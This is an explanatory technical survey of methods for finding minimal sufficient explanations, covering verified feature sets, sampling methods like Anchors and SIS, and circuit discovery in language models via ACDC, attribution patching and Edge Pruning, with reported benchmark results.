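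For a perceptron, it is easy to decide whether some set of k features is sufficient, because each feature contributes separately. One can rank the features by how strongly they support the prediction and check whether the top k are sufficient. For a decision tree, checking a given set is still quick, but the best combination of features may not follow any such ranking.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, examine how much feature interaction makes it hard to find a smallest sufficient set. Neural additive models pass each feature through its own small network and add the results, and the number of verification queries needed to find a smallest sufficient set for them grows only linearly with the number of features. They prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again if each small network may take several features, even when that number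 has a fixed limit. It stays manageable if the features fall into small groups that interact only internally.

For models of this grouped kind, they could compare the smallest sets with the subset-minimal sets from greedy passes. On a diabetes dataset, the smallest sets contained 8.8% of the features on average, compared with 11.6% and 9.7% for greedy passes in two different orders. On California housing data, the figures were 15.7%, 16.9% and 15.8%. The gap was much wider on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, at 21.1% against 55.2% and 62.3%, but the greedy searches there averaged about 50 minutes or more, and some may have run out of time before testing every feature. The first two datasets are probably the fairer comparison, and on those the weaker grade increased the average set size by only 2.8 percentage points at most.

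Circuits show a similar pattern. Adolfi and colleagues studied sets of neurons in multilayer perceptrons, with the other neurons removed. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for known inputs and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the circuit must work on every possible input. One can check a proposed circuit on known inputs by running it, but checking it on every possible input requires searching for one on which it fails. The problem stays hard in shallower networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several standard kinds of approximation. However, the NP-complete version can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist.

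Some more modest tasks are tractable:

- finding a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit for a known input, along with a unit that breaks it;
- finding a quasi-minimal set of neurons whose patched-in values produce a target output on known inputs;
- finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another.

Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient way to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size for a known input. All these hardness results describe the worst case, and the problem may be easier for a particular trained network.

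### How minimal published circuits are

ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits in language models, tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the behaviour little. Adolfi and colleagues argue that, because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding minimal circuits, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They suggest that this is why its circuits often contain superfluous parts.

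Later papers also use weaker criteria. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, counts a circuit as minimal if replacing any single component lowers performance by more than a threshold. This is local minimality, so a pair of components that cancel each other could remain. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks connections by estimated importance and chooses the smallest circuit size in its sweep with a mean faithfulness of at least 0.85. This shows only that the smaller sizes it tried from the same ranking fell below 0.85. Some of the chosen connections may still be unnecessary, and a different ranking might need fewer.

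Well-known circuits have failed even tests of single connections. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, added random paths to each circuit, measured the effect of removing a connection from those paths, and looked for connections in the original circuit that mattered no more than these presumably useless ones. The IOI circuit had such connections, and so did a circuit for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

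Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. As they removed more from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose at times and fell at others, perhaps because some of its heads make the right answer less likely. In such a circuit, a set that falls below a fixed faithfulness threshold can pass it again after further removals, so a greedy pass may stop well short of a subset-minimal set. A circuit for completing Python docstrings passed the minimality test, yet they could remove a few of its connections without affecting faithfulness. Removing the random connections used for comparison had almost no effect in that small model, so a connection could pass the test with only a tiny effect.

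Simple methods sometimes find the best answer. *MINAR* (2026) searched a graph of 18,240 connections in a network trained to run Bellman–Ford, an algorithm for finding shortest paths. All but one of its scoring methods recovered the ten-parameter circuit that earlier theoretical work had predicted to be optimal. On its own, this circuit had a slightly lower test error than the full network. Researchers rarely have such a prediction for language models, so without a lower bound like the one from blocking sets, they usually cannot tell how much larger a circuit is than the smallest one.

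## Finding sufficient sets of input features

To find a minimal sufficient set of input features, researchers usually run a greedy pass like the one in the previous section, in which each deletion requires a proof from a program called a verifier. Given a network and a range of inputs, the verifier tries to prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the range. The search takes the features in some order and treats each one as follows:

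1. It frees the feature, so that this feature and all those freed earlier may take any allowed value.
2. It asks the verifier whether any combination of those values can change the prediction.
3. If none can, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it at its original value for good.

The features that remain fixed at the end form a sufficient set. Because worst-case sufficiency is monotone, one pass is enough to make it subset-minimal.

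The table shows the steps of the search to find a sufficient set of inputs for f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1). A freed variable may be 0 or 1.

| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | free x1, since x2 and x3 still give 1 | keep x2, since x1 = x2 = 0 gives 0 | keep x3, since x1 = x3 = 0 gives 0 | {x2, x3} |
| x3, x2, x1 | free x3, since x1 still gives 1 | free x2, since x1 still gives 1 | keep x1, since all three at 0 give 0 | {x1} |

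Of the six possible deletion orders, the two that begin with x1 return {x2, x3} and the other four return {x1}. The function and the input are the same in every case, so the order determines which set is returned as the explanation.

Researchers usually try to free the features that seem to matter least first, hoping to free as many as possible. *FAME* points out that this is circular, because the explanation is supposed to show which features matter.

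### When the verifier runs out of time

Many verifiers use branch and bound, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes in detail. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the bound is above zero, the prediction cannot change. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0, and considers the two cases separately, which gives tighter bounds. Meanwhile, it looks for a counterexample, an allowed input that changes the prediction. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit for each query.

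If the search runs out of time on a feature, it has to keep that feature. In one example from De Palma and colleagues, a small network classifies breast tumours from nine features. The search frees six of them, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and runs out of time on features 7 and 9. The set {6, 7, 9} is certainly sufficient, but features 7 and 9 may be unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues ran this kind of search on larger image classifiers, with about 230,000 ReLUs, and allowed 60 seconds per query. It took about four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The sets contained an average of 452 features on MNIST and 731 on CIFAR-10. The search found no counterexamples, so every feature in those sets was kept because a query timed out, and nobody knows how far from minimal the sets are.

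To fix this, they let the undecided features vary in later queries too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This cut the time to about 75 minutes for MNIST and 110 for CIFAR-10, and the sets grew by about 1% or less. The search now found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 features in the average MNIST set. However, such a counterexample may rely on changes to undecided features, which the final set keeps fixed, so it doesn't prove that the set needs the feature being tested.

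### Making the proofs cheaper

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues use abstraction and refinement to carry out most of the proofs on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the resulting error, so that the small network gives each class a range certain to contain its score in the original network. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the proof also holds for the original network. If the ranges overlap, the method finds a counterexample for the small network and tries it on the original. If the counterexample changes the original network's prediction, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the test.

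Their toy network from the first section illustrates this. At the input (0, 1, 1), the second and third features were sufficient together. If only the third stays fixed and all three hidden neurons are merged, the range is 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the test is inconclusive. If only two neurons are merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These don't overlap, which proves that the third feature is sufficient by itself.

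Given enough time, the method returns the same set as ordinary deletion. It reduced the average time per image by 41% on MNIST (from 208 to 122 seconds), 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Each GTSRB image still took nearly three hours, down from six and a half. With a limit of 100 seconds per image on MNIST, the method's sets averaged 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

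Freeing several features at once also saves time, but checking each one separately doesn't show that they can be freed together. In the three-variable example, the output stays the same if only x1 or only x2 varies, but it can change if both do. *FAME* calculates the most that each feature could add to a rival class's score relative to the predicted class's score, and frees features together as long as these amounts add up to no more than the available margin. It then recalculates the bounds and tries to free more.

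On a convolutional network for traffic signs, *FAME* kept an average of 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, a leading deletion method, kept 338 and took 185 seconds. Adding a pass with an exact verifier to ensure minimality raised *FAME*'s time to 138 seconds without making the sets any smaller. On a fully connected network for the same task, *FAME* was faster but kept more features than VeriX+, 333 compared with 313. *FAME* doesn't need the order of features fixed in advance, but it still has to choose which to free first, so it also returns just one of what may be many minimal sets.

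Successive queries often differ by only one feature, so a verifier can reuse some of its work. De Palma and colleagues save the cases the verifier split the last problem into and start the next problem from them. They also start each search for a counterexample where the last one ended and vary only the newly freed feature. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, their method was up to 16 times as fast as earlier deletion procedures. In several of these tests, most of the gain came from the search for counterexamples.

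Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse the verifier's conclusions from earlier queries. A learned conflict is a combination of active and inactive ReLUs for which the verifier has already ruled out a change of prediction. It remains valid for any range of inputs within the original one, but not necessarily for a larger range. After a successful deletion, the next query includes inputs that the last one did not, so the old conflicts may not apply. During deletion, they therefore help only after the search fails to free a group of features and tries a smaller group.

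Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced conflicts that the search could reuse. For those 70, reuse reduced the average set size from 848.5 to 844.2 features within the time limit. The paper's largest speed-up, 1.9 times, is for a different task, in which the verifier repeatedly divides a range of inputs into smaller parts.

### Models that make the search easier

These methods reduce the computation needed for proofs, but they still return whichever minimal set the search happens to reach, which may not be the smallest. Finding a smallest set is practical for neural additive models. Each feature has its own small network, so the most it can lower the score doesn't depend on the other features.

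Suppose the score is 6.5 points above the threshold for the predicted class, and four features could lower it by at most 6, 3, 2 and 1 points. A set is sufficient if the features outside it cannot lower the score by more than 6.5 points in total. A search that starts with all four features and removes those with the smallest effects first can remove the 1-, 2- and 3-point features, which leaves one feature in the set. A search that removes the 6-point feature first cannot remove any others, so it ends with three. Both sets are subset-minimal.

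Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into an algorithm. A verifier calculates bounds on each feature's largest effect and narrows them only until the ranking of features is clear. These calculations can run in parallel because each involves just one small network. The algorithm then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features it must keep. The number of queries to the full model therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas deletion needs one query per feature.

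The table compares this algorithm with deletion in two orders, one by feature number and one based on how sensitive the output is to each feature. Each cell gives the average set size and the average time.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion by number | Deletion by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
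| HELOC | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

On the credit data, changing the deletion order reduced the average set from 12.4 features to 3.8, almost the smallest possible. On the breast cancer data, the same change made hardly any difference and left sets four times as large as necessary. A sensible order can help a lot, but judging how much requires knowing the size of the smallest set. The new algorithm was sometimes slower, taking longer on HELOC than deletion in either order.

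Many practical problems need models in which features interact. Refaeli and colleagues propose an exact method for models with small separate groups of interacting features, and an approximate method for models in which any two features may interact. The approximate method uses a stricter test that allows a feature to take different values in different parts of the model. For example, suppose a model adds two components that both depend on x2. They contribute −2 and 3 if x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can safely vary. The stricter test also allows the impossible case in which both components contribute −2, so it keeps x2 in the set.

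Every set that passes the stricter test is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. The method was faster than deletion in either order on eight of nine datasets, but returned the smallest average sets on only four. On US census income data, it took 63 seconds on average and kept 26% of the features, while the better of the two deletion orders took 2,200 seconds and kept 45%. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, it kept 51%, compared with 40% for the better deletion order.

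These savings apply only to additive models. Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting the important interactions in an ordinary network and training an additive model that includes them, but any guarantee would then apply to the new model, not the original. They also note that verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. Explaining the predictions of those networks requires a weaker test.

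### Testing by sampling

Sampling methods try many values for the features outside the set, but prove nothing about the values they don't try. The best known is *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which needs only the model's predictions. An anchor is a rule made of conditions on the input, such as "this word is present". Its precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the input meets the rule and everything else varies at random. Its coverage is the probability that a random input meets the rule. *Anchors* searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold, such as 0.95.

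The search builds rules up from nothing:

1. It starts with an empty rule and makes a candidate for each condition it could add.
2. It samples inputs that meet each candidate rule and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Candidates that are hard to separate get more samples.
3. It keeps the few most precise candidates and extends each by another condition.
4. When it is statistically confident that a rule has reached the threshold, the rule becomes eligible, and the eligible rule with the greatest coverage wins.

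For the three-variable function at (1, 1, 1), let the variables be fair, independent bits. The rule x1 = 1 has precision 1 and coverage 0.5. The rule x2 = x3 = 1 also has precision 1, but its coverage is only 0.25. The rule x2 = 1 has precision 0.75, which is too low. Anchors therefore selects {x1}, whereas deletion returns {x1} or {x2, x3} depending on the order in which features are deleted. Coverage gives a reason to choose one set over another, though the choice depends on the input distribution.

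Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What Made You Do This?*, introduced sufficient input subsets, or SIS. Their method replaces features with a fixed value, such as the average pixel, and calls a set sufficient if the score for the predicted class stays above a chosen threshold. It has three stages:

1. Mask the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss leaves the score highest, until none remain.
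2. Restore them in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features form the first set.
3. Mask that set permanently and repeat the process with the remaining features, stopping when they can no longer reach the threshold together.

On the three-variable function, with 0 as the replacement value, SIS returns both {x1} and {x2, x3}, however it breaks ties, because the two sets share no features. If the function were x1 AND (x2 OR x3), the minimal sets would be {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. SIS would find one of them, mask its features, including x1, and stop without finding the other. Each masking step also tries every remaining feature, so an image with 1,024 pixels needs more than 500,000 evaluations for the first set alone.

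Later tests cast doubt on how reliable these sets are. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check whether sets from Anchors and SIS stayed sufficient when the other pixels varied within a small radius. On MNIST, 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets passed. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% and 0%.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) report much higher figures in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. About 98% of the sets from each method held on MNIST, and about 85% on CIFAR-10. However, they searched for damaging changes with an adversarial attack, which can miss some. A verifier can err in the other direction by failing to prove a true claim. The two papers also used different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the attacks missed.

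Additive models allow a cleaner comparison of sampling with proof. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues replaced each proof in their algorithm with 1,000 evenly spaced samples and checked the resulting sets with a verifier. Sampling took 5 seconds instead of 133 on the credit data, and 7 instead of 318 on HELOC. It also gave smaller sets, but only 31% and 25% of them, respectively, were provably sufficient. The samples can miss narrow peaks and dips in a feature's effect, so the algorithm can wrongly leave that feature out of the set.

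Whether a set is sufficient also depends on what replaces the features outside it. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur set all MNIST pixels outside each set to 0, the prediction stayed the same for only 16% of the Anchors sets and 46% of the SIS sets.

Recent papers on verified explanations use Anchors and SIS mainly as baselines. Verifiers have replaced them where a guarantee is important and the network is small enough to verify. For larger image classifiers, *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of SIS that uses gradients to remove pixels in batches. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposed a search that runs in parallel from several starting points and improves each set by small changes. Of the methods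 tested in that paper, including Anchors, only this search consistently did better than random search across six datasets.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

The most serious objection to these methods concerns the inputs they use to test the network. Carter, Jain and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classifiers can remain confident when 95% of an image is masked and the remaining pixels mean nothing to people. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pixels near the border could be sufficient, although the object is usually elsewhere. They call this overinterpretation, which means that a classifier is highly confident in a class when people see no evidence for it.

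One interpretation is that the explanation is bad. The training images are never 95% blank, so training doesn't determine how the network should respond to one that is. Hase and colleagues argue that its response then depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as its random initial weights. A set that is sufficient on such an input may reveal little about how the network responds to ordinary images.

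Carter, Jain and colleagues think the model is bad. The pixels in their sets come unaltered from real images, and networks trained on such pixels alone can still reach high test accuracy. This is strong evidence that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, which a classifier could learn instead of the object's shape. It is weaker evidence that the original network relies on those patterns when the whole image is visible, because a network trained only on scattered pixels has nothing else to learn from.

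Both interpretations could be partly right, and they suggest different remedies. Hase and colleagues change the training so that inputs with missing features are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Carter, Jain and colleagues reduced overinterpretation by combining several networks or by randomly dropping parts of the input during training. Verified explanations with a small radius largely avoid the problem because they cover only inputs close to the original, but they cannot show what the network would do if the other features were missing altogether.

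### Networks trained to output their own sets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur also train on masked inputs. They argue that masking features at random may hide the ones that determine the class, so they train the network to select which features to keep. Alongside its prediction, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form its explanation. During training, the network then runs a second time on an input that keeps those features and replaces the others.

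Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first penalises wrong predictions, as usual. The second penalises the network when the masked input doesn't produce the same class as the full input. The third penalises large sets, since otherwise the network could keep every feature. Masking can replace the features outside the set with a fixed baseline, random values, or the most damaging values an attack finds within a small radius.

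The table gives results for image classifiers trained against attacks. "Held" is the share of test images for which an attack on the other pixels failed to change the prediction. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Held | Anchors: pixels kept, held | SIS: pixels kept, held | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
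| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | 9.0%, 97.5% | 2.4%, 98.1% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 0.9%, 84.6% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | 20.3%, 88.9% | 0.2%, 77.3% | −4.7 |

The trained networks produce a set in a fraction of a millisecond, while Anchors and SIS take minutes per image on ImageNet. The networks' sets also hold more often on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, nearly one in five of the networks' sets failed. Anchors' sets failed less often there, but were about 40 times as large.

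The advantage was clearest on SNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. 96% of the trained network's sets preserved the prediction when the other words were replaced by a mask token, compared with 49% for SIS. The trained network kept 39% of the words, three times as many as SIS. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

This training addresses the objection that masked inputs are unfamiliar, but it doesn't make the sets meaningful to people. On MNIST with random replacement values, the network kept only 0.65% of the pixels, and its prediction stayed the same 99% of the time. That is about five pixels per image, far too few to show a digit. None of the three losses requires the chosen pixels to have led to the original prediction, so the network could learn to signal the class through its choice of pixels.

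The training also doesn't guarantee that a set is minimal. As the penalty on size approached zero, the sets converged to half of the image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur think that this half resulted largely from the network's random starting weights, and that it worked because almost any half of a digit is enough to recognise it.

The method also requires control over training, and the second pass roughly doubles the computation. It cannot explain the predictions of a network that is already in use, because retraining that network would produce a different one, with its own sufficient sets.

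## Finding circuits of attention heads, layers and connections

Verifiers cannot yet handle networks as large as language models, so researchers test circuits in those models on sample prompts. They usually search for a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour while every other connection carries a replacement value. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues described the procedure several groups had followed by hand and automated the search for connections.

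### Setting up the search

The greater-than task illustrates the choices that come first:

1. Write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. A clean prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The corrupted one replaces 1741 with 1701, so the model no longer has a reason to prefer endings above 41.
2. Choose a metric, such as the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41.
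3. Choose a graph, which fixes the components and the connections that the search may remove.
4. Choose a replacement rule. Most searches give a removed connection the value it has on the corrupted prompt.

The graph determines how long the search takes. In GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues give each attention head separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Each input can receive the token embeddings and the output of every head and MLP block in earlier layers. Across twelve layers, there are 31,320 connections into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. With a single input per head, the total would be 11,611.

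A task metric measures only the model's output on specified answer tokens. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, which compares whole distributions over tokens. If the full model gives token i probability pᵢ and the circuit gives it qᵢ, the divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is 0 when the distributions are identical. If the full model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" probability 1/2 each, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that KL divergence penalises a circuit for changes unrelated to the task, and they measure task accuracy instead.

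Testing a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it also helps. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) note that earlier papers tested circuits on the same examples they had used to find them. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they searched with 200 prompts and tested with 36,084 others.

### Removing one connection at a time

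Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), is a greedy pass over the connections. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it gives one incoming connection its corrupted value, runs the prompts and applies this rule:

remove connection c if D(H without c) − D(H) < τ.

Here H is the graph that remains so far, D is the average KL divergence between the full model's output and that of the graph in brackets, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. If the divergence rises by τ or more, the search restores the connection. Once a component has no outgoing connections, nothing it receives can affect the output, so the search removes its incoming connections too.

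A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried 11 thresholds on Pythia language models doing a copying task, in which a sequence of words appears twice and the model has to continue the second copy as the first one continued. In Pythia-410m, whose graph has 80,581 connections, a threshold of 0.0001 kept 5,949 of them, 0.00025 kept 3,444 and 0.00063 kept 2,073. The circuit with 3,444 connections retained 96.8% of the model's accuracy.

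The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but the increases add up, so removing n connections could raise it by almost nτ. For the middle circuit that limit is about 19, which is too loose to be useful, since the measured divergence on held-out prompts was 0.285. Researchers therefore have to test the finished circuits and choose among them. Makou and colleagues discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. They then picked by hand from the remaining circuits that kept at least 80% of the accuracy and had a divergence below 0.5. Another researcher could reasonably choose the next threshold up or down and report a circuit about half or twice the size.

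ACDC's best early result was on the greater-than task, where it kept 68 connections, all of which a manual study had already found. It was less reliable on other tasks. In one, the order in which it tested connections changed the result. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Removing such a head improves the logit difference, so a search using that metric discards it. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads in the IOI circuit only at very small thresholds.

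ACDC's success also depended on the replacement rule. In tests on two tiny transformers with known circuits, it recovered both circuits exactly at any positive threshold when removed connections carried zeros, but did poorly when they carried corrupted values. One of these models performs the same task as the tiny transformer in Miller and colleagues' example.

The main obstacle is time, because every connection needs its own test. Running ACDC on 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small took Bhaskar and colleagues more than five hours on a modern GPU. CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times as large as GPT-2 small, has 3.9 million connections.

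### Scoring every connection at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the connection from component u to component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v).

The first factor is the difference between u's output on the corrupted prompt and on the clean one. The second is the gradient, which measures how fast a loss L changes with v's input on the clean prompt. The loss can be the task metric with its sign reversed. The product estimates how much L would rise if only this connection carried its corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the connections, and the researcher keeps the k connections with the largest absolute scores.

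The estimate treats the loss as a straight line between the clean and corrupted values. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that the scores matched the measured effects weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for curvature.

The error is worse where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric is the smaller of z and 1, where z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting z lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the metric is flat at z = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and so is the score. KL divergence causes this problem for every connection, because it is at its minimum of 0 when the model runs unchanged, which makes all its gradients 0.

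Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v) at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1 to m.

Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the example, if z changes linearly with the blend, the five gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change in z, −2, gives −0.8, which is close to the true change of −1. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the blended prompts are not at its minimum.

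Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on the corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on the clean ones. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task when both used the task metric. The gap was widest on tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. EAP's circuits were useless there until they had about 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored an essential connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 with the logit difference as the metric, while circuits chosen by measuring each connection's effect directly soon passed 0.8.

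EAP-IG can also introduce error, because it multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, although the activation may change unevenly along the path. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this can rank connections in the wrong order. For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 10. The true effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, but the average-gradient formula gives 5.5. Their alternative, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by the change in activation in that step.

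Even perfect scores would measure each connection only while all the others are intact. If two connections can stand in for each other, both score near zero, and a ranking may drop both. ACDC removes the first but keeps the second, because removing it as well would change the output too much. Taking the top-scoring connections can also include some that lead nowhere. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy selection gave more faithful circuits than taking the top scores, and they delete any component left without an input or an output.

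### Learning which connections to keep

A third approach searches for the whole set together. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, leaves the model's weights alone and gives each connection a mask z between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) y′ⱼ],

where yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j in the current run and y′ⱼ its output on the corrupted prompt. At z = 1 the connection is intact, at z = 0 it carries its corrupted value, and in between it carries a mixture, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it. Training minimises

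KL(full model, circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²,

where s is the share of connections removed and t is a target that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust as well, to keep the pressure on s. Random noise during training pushes most masks to exactly 0 or 1, and rounding settles the rest. Bhaskar and colleagues found that masks on connections alone struggled to reach very small circuits, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing connections together.

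Because each component now reads its own mixture, the program has to store every earlier output separately, which takes a lot of memory. The search on CodeLlama-13B used 32 high-end GPUs. On a task of evaluating logical expressions such as "(not False) and True", it found a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million connections. The circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. Despite the similar accuracies, it gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the test examples.

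DiscoGP, which Yu and colleagues introduced, can learn masks for both connections and individual weights. What it removes, it sets to zero. Its objective adds three losses, with weights that the researcher chooses:

| Loss | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −Σ log p(ŷ given x), from the kept set | giving the full model's own answer ŷ |
| Completeness | −Σ (1/K) log p(yₖ given x), from everything else | leaving the rest of the model unable to choose among the K answers |
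| Sparsity | average of σ(l) over all masks | keeping little |

In the last row, l is the number that training adjusts for each mask, and σ(l) is the probability that the mask keeps its connection or weight.

The completeness loss conflicts with minimality. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1), {x1} is a minimal sufficient set, but x2 and x3 can still produce the output without it. A set whose removal prevents the output must contain x1 and at least one of x2 and x3, and no such set is minimal, because x1 alone is sufficient. DiscoGP's objective is therefore better suited to finding all the routes to an answer than to finding the shortest explanation.

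Learning a mask may produce a subgraph that does the task in a way the full model doesn't. Conmy and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested an older mask method on a "reset" network, which lacked the trained network's ability at the task. The method could still improve its score there, especially when removed parts were set to zero. They concluded that it was somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

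### Circuits and sheaves

DiscoGP's use of zeros sets a stricter standard for sufficiency. ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning normally test a circuit in a patched run, where the rest of the model still supplies activations from the corrupted prompt. Yu and colleagues argue that those activations retain most of the original information. When they set everything outside some well-known circuits to zero, performance fell almost to chance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls a subgraph a "sheaf" if it contributes to the behaviour and can perform the task with the rest of the model set to zero.

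In the IOI prompts of Hanna and colleagues, for instance, the corrupted version changes only the second "John" to another name. The corrupted run still supplies the sentence structure, the word positions and the fact that a name should come next, so a circuit only has to determine which name to choose. A sheaf has to supply the other information as well.

Wang and colleagues' results under zero ablation may be noisy because a model rarely encounters zeroed activations in training, so it can break even when the removed parts are unimportant. Yu and colleagues instead take the noise as a sign that the circuit was incomplete. A circuit's failure under zero ablation doesn't show which explanation is right. If a sheaf works under zero ablation, it is sufficient on its own, but some of its connections may only replace constant background values that a patched run would have provided.

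A circuit is therefore better for finding the parts of the model that respond to a given difference between prompts, and a sheaf is better for finding the parts that could do the task by themselves. *IBCircuit*, another optimisation method, does not require designing corrupted activations for each task. On IOI and greater-than, its circuits were smaller and more faithful than those of other recent methods.

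### Which search works best

Whether EAP or ACDC finds circuits better depends on how one measures success. Syed and colleagues counted how many connections from hand-made circuits each method recovered, and EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks. But hand-made circuits probably include superfluous connections and omit important ones, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a method works.

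Comparing circuits of the same size is more informative. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for IOI with 30 templates in GPT-2 small, where each circuit kept about 3.4% of the connections:

| Method | KL with 200 prompts | Time | KL with 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | too slow |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

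By this measure, only Edge Pruning's circuit did better than guessing between the two names, which would score about 0.69. More prompts didn't improve EAP's results. On two simpler tasks, including IOI with one template, Edge Pruning had little advantage until the circuits became very small.
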